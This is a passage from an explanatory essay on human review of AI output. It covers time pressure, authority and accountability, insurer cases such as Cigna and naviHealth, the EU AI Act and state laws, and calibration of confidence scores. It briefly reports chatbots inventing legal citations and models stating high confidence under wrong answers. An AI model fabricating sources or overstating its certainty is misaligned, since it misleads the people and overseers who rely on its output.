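One objection to this model is that its worker cares about results and effort but has no sense of duty. Many professionals check because they think it is part of their job, even when the results don't justify the effort. The Danish engineer who read AI-generated code line by line may be an example.

The model can include part of this by giving a larger ℓ to someone who would feel terrible about sending a family the wrong decision. But because errors are rare, ℓ would have to be very large to make checking worthwhile. At 95% accuracy, a worker with a skill of 0.5 would start checking only if ℓ rose from 6 to more than 22.

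A duty to check regardless of the result is different, because it gives the checking itself value. In the model it would work like a reward for effort, and for the same worker it would have to offset more than 60% of the burden of checking. Some people may well feel a duty that strong. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why checking tends to weaken than for predicting what a particular nurse or caseworker will do. Even a conscientious reviewer, however, cannot do 800 minutes of work in 150 minutes.

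The model also leaves out false alarms, so its workers never reject a correct output, and it has not had a real test. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate its parameters using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 chest X-rays. A diagnosis counted as a success if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, which succeeded in 36.8% by itself. From these figures they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. However, the recorded times were longer with the AI than without it, and the calculation subtracts an estimate of the time spent on data entry. They present the result as an illustration, and it is too fragile to use as anything more.

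### When a better AI gets less help

More accurate AI can make the combined result worse. One worker in the model is poor at checking, and the effort of manual work is set at 1. When the AI is right 65% of the time, this worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, delegating becomes worthwhile for the worker, who then accepts every output unchecked, and the success rate falls to 70%. The worker is better off because the effort saved outweighs the loss from extra errors, but the employer, who has more at stake in each result, may not be.

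Qi and Wang reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their model, a worker divides limited capacity among projects, so spending less effort on each one lets the worker finish more. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a larger and more capable AI always improves total performance, because the worker can safely shift effort to additional projects. A worker who overestimates the AI withdraws too much effort, and over some range of AI sizes the resulting failures outweigh the AI's improvement. Qi and Wang call this the "scaling paradox". If the worker underestimates the AI, performance still improves, but more slowly.

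Accurate information about the AI would help Qi and Wang's overconfident worker, but not the worker in the previous example, who already knows how accurate the AI is. That worker would need a greater stake in the result or checking that takes less time or effort.

It is unclear how common overestimation is. Skitka's students underestimated their aid, and the SNAP caseworkers could hardly judge their chatbot. Both models are theoretical and show that a better AI can lead to worse results, but not how often it does.

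### Experiments under time pressure

Experiments can test whether people rely on AI more when they are in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw its advice at once, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

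In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without a timer. The timer showed a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle, but participants could take longer. They earned a full point for the best medicine and half a point for the second-best.

| Help from the AI | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Agreed with wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 66% | Not applicable |
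| None | Yes | 44 | 51% | Not applicable |
| Advice shown first | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Advice shown first | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

With a timer, people who saw the advice first accepted much more of the flawed advice. Their scores hardly changed, partly because second-best medicines still earned half a point. They also worked almost twice as fast, so in 20 minutes they could treat about 29 aliens instead of 16. That could be worthwhile for a task where mistakes do little harm, but for benefit decisions the harm from extra wrong letters might outweigh the time saved.

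These participants spent an average of 41 seconds on a puzzle when the timer recommended 60, so the pressure made them use less time than they had. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the timer switched on or off every five minutes. Acceptance of flawed advice did not rise significantly, apparently because people who had worked with the timer kept up the pace after it disappeared. If office workers do the same, they could keep working at the pace of a busy month after it ends.

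Having more time can also increase reliance on AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants gave an initial answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. They were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the time allowed for the initial answer depended on the task.

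One way to reconcile these results is that hurried people tend to keep whichever answer came first, their own or the AI's. This does not quite fit Swaroop and colleagues' study, where participants who answered first accepted slightly more flawed advice when timed. But if the explanation is broadly right, time pressure is especially risky for people who review finished drafts, because they always start with the AI's answer.

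The best recent evidence on professionals comes from *Stuck on Suggestions*, by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026). They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

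Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 assessments (7%) both with and without the countdown. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it does not measure how often the experts followed wrong advice. But when wrong advice did overturn a correct judgement, the final estimate missed the true percentage by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. The experts also gave the AI more weight with the countdown, with a score of 0.54 instead of 0.48 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate).

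So few judgements were overturned that the increase in the size of the errors could be partly due to chance. Overall, the experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI, even during the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not a clock on the screen. Someone with a hundred cases left may respond differently from someone with ten seconds left, for example by skipping some checks entirely.

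More time helps people check information, but it may not be enough. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with sufficient time were better at judging whether information was relevant and trustworthy. Even with sufficient time, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one. The paper advises caution because the differences were modest. One possible explanation is that people with constant access to AI spend some of the extra time on things other than checking sources.

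None of these experiments followed people through a working day of reviewing text. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes a planned experiment that would come closer. Participants will work on a literature review containing invented citations while system logs record what they verify under different levels of time pressure.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

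An organisation can also design a process in which people hardly check at all. In the ProPublica investigation *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported that Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the US, used an algorithm to flag claims for tests or procedures that it did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. The system, called PxDx, predates the current wave of generative AI, but the doctors had the same formal role as the benefits reviewer.

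According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month. At four minutes each, the benefits reviewer's pace, those would have taken 4,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor, also quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, said, "We literally click and submit." Processing 50 claims took ten seconds.

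The system let doctors deny claims without opening the patient's file, so many claims probably received no individual review. The average of about a second per claim therefore does not mean that a doctor looked at each one for that long.

Two Cigna health plan members later sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that Cigna had broken state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify the standard codes doctors use to describe diagnoses and procedures.

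That reply would be somewhat convincing if the only question were whether two codes match, since software can check this reliably and a doctor who read the whole file might add little. But a doctor who signs without reading adds nothing. And if something in the patient's history justified an unusual test, no one could tell from the codes alone.

The case also shows a weakness in Huang and colleagues' model, which assumes that the institution has more to gain from correct results than the worker does. Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna knew many patients would pay a bill rather than appeal. If so, wrongly denying a claim could save the company money, and the company would have little reason to give its doctors more time.

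### Checking as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the reviewer's shortage of time will become a problem for the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) In their model, the cost of automating work falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the work falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. People's capacity to check results and take responsibility for them then replaces intelligence as the scarce resource.

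Catalini and colleagues use this to explain which AI products succeeded first. People can judge a chat reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds, so checking took little effort compared with the value of the output. Longer and more consequential tasks are harder to check, but competition still pushes companies to automate them. Catalini and colleagues are most worried about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A company that uses unchecked output keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the risk.

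Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, and if AI takes over that work, fewer people will learn enough to check it. Experts who turn their knowledge into training data help build their own replacements. Using one AI system to check another could ease the shortage, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots and create false confidence.

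Suppose the benefits office doubles the number of drafts to 400 a day without giving the reviewer more time. At the same error rate, 20 drafts are wrong. The reviewer can still check only about 37 in full and finds about 1.9 errors, so the number of wrong drafts that get through rises from about 8 to about 18.

The argument depends on how hard it is to reduce the time that checking takes. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology", which is a stronger claim than the argument requires. The amount a checker has to read can change, although reading speed may be more or less fixed. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in tools that make AI systems easier to observe, in reliable reference data and in training. They also want companies to bear more of the liability for failures, so that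 skipping checks becomes less profitable.

Their paper is theoretical and does not measure how fast the effort of checking is falling in any occupation, and the rate probably varies a lot. Links to source documents could make many checks much shorter, but no similar tool exists for judging whether a claimant's explanation is believable. If better tools reduced a full check from four minutes to one, the benefits reviewer could check 150 of the 200 drafts in the same 150 minutes and reach 7.5 of the ten errors instead of 1.9.

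## Authority: whether the worker can reject the output, and who answers for it

Suppose the benefits reviewer has enough time to open the payslips and sees that the draft letter understates the claimant's income. The wrong letter may still go out if the reviewer lacks the authority to stop it or would face consequences for doing so.

*Formal authority* is the power that written rules or the software give a worker. The benefits reviewer has it because the software has a button for rejecting a draft. *Decision authority* is the practical power to reject, change or delay an output without needing permission or being penalized. If each rejection requires a supervisor's signature, or counts against the reviewer in an annual appraisal, the reviewer still has formal authority but little decision authority.

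*Accountability* means having to explain an outcome or bear its consequences. It often falls on people without authority. An employee on the agency's phone line may have to explain a refusal they did not make and cannot reverse, while the director who set the number of drafts at 200 a day may never speak to a claimant.

Extra work can weaken decision authority as much as a formal penalty. The crowdworkers who checked greenhouse gas figures reported fewer errors when they also had to enter the right value. Extra work can also discourage people from looking for errors. In the main example of Huang and colleagues' model of checking, finding an error is worth 8 to the worker. If the worker also had to justify each rejection, and this took as much effort as redoing the task (2.5), finding an error would be worth only 5.5, and the lowest skill at which checking is worthwhile would rise from 0.18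 to 0.26. A worker with a skill of 0.25, who would have caught 15% of the errors, would then stop checking. The employer would see no rejections from this worker and might conclude that the AI was doing well.

### The double bind

Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) describes a hypothetical computer consultant much like the expert systems engineers were building at the time. Its designers focus on making its answers usually right, and leave the user to enter the data and catch the bad answers. The user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle override the machine.

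Woods doubted that users could do this in practice. They could really only accept an answer or reject it. He expected some to reject everything, finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable if necessary. He expected others to accept everything and give up their responsibility, because the consequences of overriding the machine and being wrong would be too severe for them. He called this danger a *responsibility/authority double bind*.

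The second habit follows from how an organisation distributes blame. Let p be the probability that a draft is wrong, A the blame for approving a wrong draft and R the blame for rejecting a correct one. A reviewer who wants to minimise blame rejects the draft only if pA > (1 − p)R, or p > R / (R + A). If A and R are equal, the reviewer rejects any draft that is more likely wrong than right. If R is nine times A, the reviewer has to be more than 90% sure that the draft is wrong. A claimant would want approving a wrong draft to bring more blame than rejecting a correct one, because a needless rejection delays the letter by a day or so, while a wrong refusal can cost the claimant a month's rent.

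Woods compared the machine with a human specialist. A doctor who refers a patient to a specialist generally hands over both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the decision. When a computer takes over the decision, the user remains responsible for it, because a computer cannot be held responsible.

Woods's consultant was imaginary, although he cited earlier reports of the same double bind with simpler decision aids. People who review AI drafts today also have more than two options, since they can correct one sentence and keep the rest. Woods proposed that the machine supply evidence to help a person decide, instead of a solution to accept or reject. In the benefits office, the system might list the payslips with their dates and flag two that fall in the same month. The reviewer would then work out the income and write the letter, so the agency would lose much of the time it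 hoped to save.

### Three roles for AI at work

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) examines how authority and accountability are divided in real jobs. It draws on interviews with 16 US workers who regularly used AI systems: six doctors, five people in banking, and five in jobs such as restaurant work, recruiting and supply-chain analysis. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The study found that the AI had one of three roles.

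| Role of the AI | Who decides | Who has to answer | What workers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (healthcare) | The doctor | The doctor | To know when and why the AI might be unreliable |
| Arbiter (finance) | The AI system | The banker, to the customer | Reasons and next steps to pass on, and a way to record special circumstances |
| Manager (scheduling, hiring and similar) | The AI sets the default | Anyone who departs from the default | To see and challenge patterns in its decisions |

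The doctors worked with software that flagged abnormalities or suggested diagnoses, and overriding it was a normal part of their job. One radiologist wanted the software to warn when a scan's quality, or a mismatch between the scan and the training data, might limit its performance. The radiologist also thought experts and trainees needed different explanations, but the software gave everyone the same one.

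The bankers used systems that approved or refused loans. One pointed out that customers are "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me". Another had seen two friends in very similar situations apply and only one get approved, and could only apologise. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical crisis or a natural disaster. They thought the system had missed this context, but it gave them few ways to add it. The bankers came in after a decision had taken effect, as what Lee and colleagues call the "explainer-of-record", so they were not humans in the loop in the sense of having to approve it first.

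People in the third group could often depart from the system's output, but they had to be ready to defend themselves. A recruiting director said the AI's recommendation became the starting point, so choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". A crew member at a chain said someone came in to check whether staff were following the scheduling system, and that staff followed it for a while after each visit and then went back to doing what they liked.

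An analyst who worked with such a system said, by contrast, that people who ignored its output broke everything for everyone else. Schedules and supplies depend on each other, so an organisation can have good reason to discourage people from departing from a plan whenever they disagree with it. It has less reason in the benefits office, where correcting one family's letter does not affect the next family's.

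The paper's term for the general problem is *accountability–authority asymmetry*, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI system. The asymmetry was clearest among the bankers. The idea is close to Woods's double bind, but the user Woods described could reject the system's answer, while some of the bankers could hardly influence it.

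Sixteen interviews can show that these arrangements exist, but not how common they are. Each role came almost entirely from one kind of workplace, so the bankers' complaints may have more to do with banking than with the division of authority. The researchers did not interview the people who chose the systems, or any customers or patients. The interviews are also older than the paper, since a 2024 article used another part of the same sessions. The systems mostly detected, scored or scheduled things, whereas someone who reviews text from a language model can usually see and edit every word, and so has more control over the output than the bankers had.

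### A 1% target at naviHealth

A performance target can take away authority that a worker formally has. naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US public insurance programme for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

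Ross and Herman (2023), in a series for the health news site STAT, described how naviHealth's case managers used these predictions. A case manager gathered the patient's records, ran the algorithm, and either pressed for more days or recommended that payment stop. A company physician made the final decision. According to internal documents, the 2022 target for case managers was to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and the 2023 target was less than 1%.

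The company calculated this over a group of patients, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay a total of 101. One case manager had 27 patients and showed the reporters a prediction of 17 days for one of them. If all 27 had the same prediction, the total would be 459 days and the 1% margin less than five. An association of nursing homes told the Senate about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. One such patient would use more than three times the margin, and the case manager could meet the target only if other patients left earlier than predicted.

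Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. She recalled a 78-year-old man who could not yet climb the stairs in his home after knee surgery. Instead of extending his stay, a manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. Other former employees said the algorithm itself was useful, and the problems started when managers began treating its prediction as a deadline.

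UnitedHealth rejected the claim that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. It said medical directors make these decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that it judges employees on many factors. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target used company-wide data and did not apply to any individual patient's care. If case managers missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at possible reasons.

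This reply conflicts with the documents less than it seems to. A medical director can make every final decision while a target discourages case managers from asking for more days, so that the director sees fewer cases in which anyone disagreed with the algorithm. In 2021, employees complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations to continue care, and a supervisor answered that this physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company was not aware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read all the documents. If the employees were right, a physician who did not know the patients had the authority to overrule staff who did.

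The articles rely on internal documents and a few former employees, most of them anonymous. They show what the target was and how some people experienced it, but not how many patients lost care because of it. The Medicare agency says an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but may not end care based on that prediction alone.

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 10,000 patients denied coverage, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure cannot be applied to the other 9,980.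 Potter criticizes the insurance industry, but his account makes the figure less alarming than the headlines did. A naviHealth spokesperson said the lawsuit had no merit and that the company did not use the model to determine coverage, The Hospitalist reported. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the algorithm, according to Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. The case was still going on in September 2026.

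### Reasons only for rejections

Software can also make rejection harder without any target. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend immigration cases for officials to act on. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training materials for the tool after a year of requests. Its report *Automating the hostile environment* says that officials had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they had longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

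The group argued that officials with tight targets and a backlog would be tempted to accept recommendations without much thought. Suppose the benefits agency introduced the same rule and each explanation took two minutes to write. The reviewer has 45 seconds per draft, so explaining one rejection would take as long as reviewing almost three other drafts, and correcting the letter would take additional time.

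The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because an official still has to enter it in another system. The tool applies fixed rules, not ones learned from data, and it recommends which case to work on next, not whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International believes, from its reading of the training materials, that the tool also covers bail conditions and deportations.

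The commissioner accepted the ministry's description, but he was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents and did not test how officials use the tool. Computer Weekly reports that Privacy International later filed a complaint with the same regulator, alleging that the Home Office's use of IPIC and a second tool breaks privacy law. Lawyers for some of the migrants said in Privacy International's announcement that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving reasons.

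Unlike naviHealth, the Home Office has no target for rejections, which counts in its favour. The second step, in another system, also gives officials a chance to reconsider. But neither point explains why officials should have to give reasons only for rejections. One possible justification is that the reasons help the developers improve the rules. The Home Office could collect them with a short list of options to click, or ask for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and rejections. With the sample, it would also learn why officials agreed.

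### Permission to override an alert

Sometimes a worker can reject an output only with someone else's permission. In 2023 a cancer nurse in California told the *Wall Street Journal* about an automated alert that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She believed the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can cause similar blood counts. The hospital's rules required nurses to follow the sepsis procedure unless a doctor approved an override. The nurse said she could also be disciplined if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She therefore drew the patient's blood as the procedure required, and the patient turned out not to have sepsis.

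A hospital can defend such a rule because sepsis can kill quickly, a blood test does comparatively little harm, and a second opinion protects patients from a nurse who is confident but mistaken. One case in which the nurse was right does not show how often nurses are right when they disagree with the alert.

The threat of discipline is harder to defend than the need for a doctor's approval. A nurse who is 80% sure that an alert is false might ask a doctor who answers in two minutes, but may not ask if the doctor is busy and a mistake could harm the nurse's career. The hospital would then lose the nurse's knowledge in the cases where it could help most. The hospital could still require the doctor's approval, but guarantee a quick answer and promise not to punish reasonable requests that turn out to be mistaken.

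### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, called this person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, a human operator with limited control absorbs the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

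One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, but a light on the control panel had misled them. The light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close an important valve, and the valve was stuck open.

The death of a pedestrian hit by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Arizona in 2018 fits the idea only in part. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter automation complacency. The driver could have watched the road, so some of the blame is fair, but Uber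 had given one person a long, monotonous monitoring job of the kind that people are known to do badly.

*Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) raises the same question about health workers who follow an algorithm's dangerous recommendation. Khan asks whether they have the training to interpret the system, what pressure they face to accept its output, and whether they have the right to reject it. These questions are a reasonable test of whether it is fair to blame the worker. The Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches had the medical training to judge them, but the process gave them little reason to open a file.

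### Whether accountability makes people more careful

Someone who expects to answer for a result has a reason to check it, so an organisation that never blamed reviewers might get worse reviews. In a simulated-flight study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance, and these students made fewer omission and commission errors than the others. This fits the researchers' earlier finding that off-loading responsibility to the aid was associated with more errors.

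The students could act on what they found, because the gauges were on the same screen and nobody punished them for contradicting the aid. A person who cannot reject an output can check it more carefully but cannot act on what they find. Making the bankers more accountable for loan refusals might have led them to prepare better apologies, but it could not have changed the decisions.

It also matters whom people have to answer to. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and their audience must care about accuracy and about how they reached their decisions. They must also not know which answer the audience prefers, because people who know tend to give that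 answer.

By this standard, naviHealth's case managers had the wrong kind of accountability. They answered to supervisors who wanted stays to match the algorithm's prediction, so the easiest way to avoid trouble was to agree with it. A benefits agency could do better by picking a few approved and a few rejected drafts at random each week and asking the reviewer to explain each decision. The reviewer would not know in advance which drafts would be picked or which answer the supervisor expected.

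Elish's argument and the experiment therefore support different parts of the same policy. Naming an accountable person can improve checking if that person has the authority, information and time to act. If they don't, naming them mostly determines in advance who will be blamed.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Giving workers the authority to reject AI output does not ensure that they catch its errors. Courts keep finding citations to cases that an AI system made up, even though a lawyer who drafts a filing with a chatbot can delete any sentence without asking permission. The lawyer also signs the filing, knows that a judge and opposing counsel will read it, and can usually check whether a cited case exists in a minute or two using a legal database.

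The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline. One lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the filing without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He particularly criticized them for standing by the invented cases after the court and the other side questioned them.

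Later penalties have often been harsher. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case about a prison after one of them added citations invented by ChatGPT to two filings. She also reprimanded them publicly and referred the matter to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had not deterred others. Two months later, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which nearly all the quotations from earlier cases were fabricated.

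These lawyers are poor examples of a moral crumple zone because they chose the tool, had full authority over the text and could have found the errors easily. Blame is less clearly fair when a junior lawyer receives a partner's 40-page draft an hour before the deadline. The junior lawyer can formally object, but may not have the time to check the draft or the standing to delay the filing.

The cases show that authority and accountability together don't guarantee checking, though accountability may still have an effect. Courts learn about the false citations that nobody caught before filing, while a lawyer who finds one in a draft deletes it and leaves no public record. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the number of sanctions without also knowing how many lawyers check AI drafts and how many errors they remove.

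The New York and Alabama cases also involved several lawyers, some of whom relied on a colleague to do the checking. When several people sign a document, each may assume that someone else has read it. An organisation that wants accountability to improve checking should therefore name the person who verifies the citations, as well as the people who sign.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, so the benefits agency's system would generally count as high-risk if it operated in the EU.

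Article 14 concerns how companies design such systems. They must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The people who do this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
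- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The Act's term "automation bias" covers much of what this field calls overreliance. For most systems that identify people by biometric data, such as their faces, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

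Article 26(2) requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act therefore does address whether the reviewer has the skills for the job, although critics of human oversight sometimes claim otherwise. It also distinguishes the button (Article 14) from the authority to press it (Article 26).

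The Act sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of decisions per day. "Necessary support" could reasonably include time, and a regulator might argue that 45 seconds is not enough for a check that takes four minutes. An agency might answer that it has provided training, a manual and a reject button, and that the Act requires nothing more specific. The Act also does not explicitly ban targets that penalise reviewers for overriding the system, although such targets would be hard to reconcile with giving reviewers the necessary authority.

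Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, because teaching students about these errors in Skitka's experiment only partly reduced them. An organisation could meet this part of the Act with a good course and still have reviewers who miss a large share of the errors.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as benefit decisions, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the amendments postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, no regulator can test what "necessary support" means in practice.

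### Laws in US states

The US has no general equivalent, but state legislatures have proposed many rules for particular sectors, and some have become law. Khan sorts these laws and bills into four kinds. The table gives an example of each, as they stood in August 2026.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the worker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Virginia law (2025): AI may not make critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement" | A place in the process |
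| Worker in command | California bill on critical infrastructure (2026) | "Unimpeded authority" to override an AI model |
| More weight for the worker's own evaluation | California bill on hiring, firing and promotion (2026) | A duty to gather independent evidence |
| Protected tasks | Illinois nursing bill (2026): AI may not carry out nursing assessments, care plans or triage decisions | Work that employers cannot hand to AI |

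Simple review is the weakest kind of human oversight. Some bills would even let a business stop disclosing that it used AI once a person has reviewed the document, so a quick glance could be enough to end that duty. Washington's new health insurance law is stricter about who reviews, requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision to deny a benefit. But physicians also signed Cigna's denials, and unless regulators define what counts as a review, an insurer could follow the same routine and claim to comply. Texas went further in 2025 and prohibited insurers from using algorithms to deny health benefits.

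The worker-in-command bills deal most directly with decision authority. The Right to Override Act, a bill in Congress, would let health workers override a clinical system when they judge it best for the patient. In principle, it would have helped the California nurse. An earlier version of the California infrastructure bill also prohibited performance measures that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations, but legislators removed that provision. Case managers at naviHealth described this kind of pressure.

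Another California bill would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. This would prevent them from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it could also weaken the incentive to check if it covered nurses who had the time and authority to reject an obviously wrong recommendation. A narrower rule could protect only workers who lacked the time or authority to do so.

None of the rules Khan describes sets a minimum time for a review. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, objects more broadly that oversight rules can lend legitimacy to systems that people cannot oversee. The California employment bill would at least require more than a click from a manager who wants to fire someone on an algorithm's recommendation. The manager would have to compile separate evidence from the employee's wider record, and a regulator could later ask to see it.

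## Confidence scores: what they tell a worker and what they cost

The benefits reviewer is allowed to reject any draft but has time to check only about 37 of the 200 in full. A *confidence score* is a number or label, such as "92%" or an orange light, meant to show how likely an AI system's output is to be correct. Scores could help the reviewer choose which drafts to check. But weighing them takes time, and a high score on a wrong draft could lead the reviewer to approve it.

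### Where scores come from

Classifiers are AI systems that sort cases into categories, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and borrowers who won't. A classifier usually calculates a probability for each category and picks the most likely one, so its developers can display that category's probability.

A language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next piece of text. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky turned these into scores for factual statements in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the words "True or False" followed by a statement, and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. If "true" had a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the raw score would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. A benefit letter is harder to score this way because it has hundreds of words, and a low probability may only mean that the model could have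 phrased a sentence differently.

Developers can also ask the model how certain it is. This works with any kind of output, but the reply is itself generated text, and "95% certain" can appear under a wrong letter as easily as under a right one. Developers can also compare several models and treat disagreement as a warning. Qazi and colleagues' traffic lights for physicians relied on other models in a similar way.

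### Calibration

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. When a system is well calibrated, outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an overconfident system that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time.

Developers can correct this if they have enough past cases with known answers. Agarwal and colleagues sorted their statements into 200 groups by raw score, then replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. The benefits agency could do the same, but it would first need many old drafts that someone had checked in full.

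Good calibration does not make a score useful. The table shows three ways of scoring the reviewer's 200 drafts, ten of which are wrong.

| Scoring method | Score on 40 of the drafts | Right among these | Score on the other 160 | Right among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated and informative | 85% | 34 (85%) | 97.5% | 156 (97.5%) |
| Calibrated but uninformative | 95% | 38 (95%) | 95% | 152 (95%) |
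| Overconfident but informative | 98% | 34 (85%) | 99.5% | 156 (97.5%) |

The uninformative method gives every draft the same score, the system's average accuracy. That score is accurate overall but doesn't help a worker choose which drafts to check. The overconfident method's scores are too high, but they are still lower for the 40 drafts that contain most of the errors.

A common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases. It is 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.2 percentage points for the overconfident method and zero for the uninformative one. An agency that compared products on this measure alone would prefer the uninformative method.

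### How often models guess

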